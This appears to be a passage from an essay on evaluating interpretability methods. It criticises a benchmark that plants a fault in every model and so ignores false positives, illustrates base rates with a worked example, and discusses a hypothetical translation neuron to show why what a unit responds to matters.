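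The original Llama model had faults of its own, and an auditor who correctly reported one of those would get no credit. Every model in *AuditBench* also has a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Suppose one model in ten is faulty, and an auditor reports a fault in 60% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 models, she would report 6 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only a quarter of her reports would be right. The study by Adebayo and colleagues did include sound models, and later benchmarks would be more useful if they did too.

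The strongest argument for planted faults is that finding faults is a realistic task, even though the network they are planted in is not realistic. Activation-prediction tests usually use the network researchers want to understand, but almost nobody cares for its own sake how strongly channel 212 responds to a photograph.

Sometimes, though, the diagnosis depends on what a unit responds to. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is treating doctors as male, which is a fault. If it responds to men, the model is only following Spanish grammar. Switching the neuron off could make the masculine article disappear in either case. To tell which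 it is, researchers would have to measure the neuron's activation on sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't.
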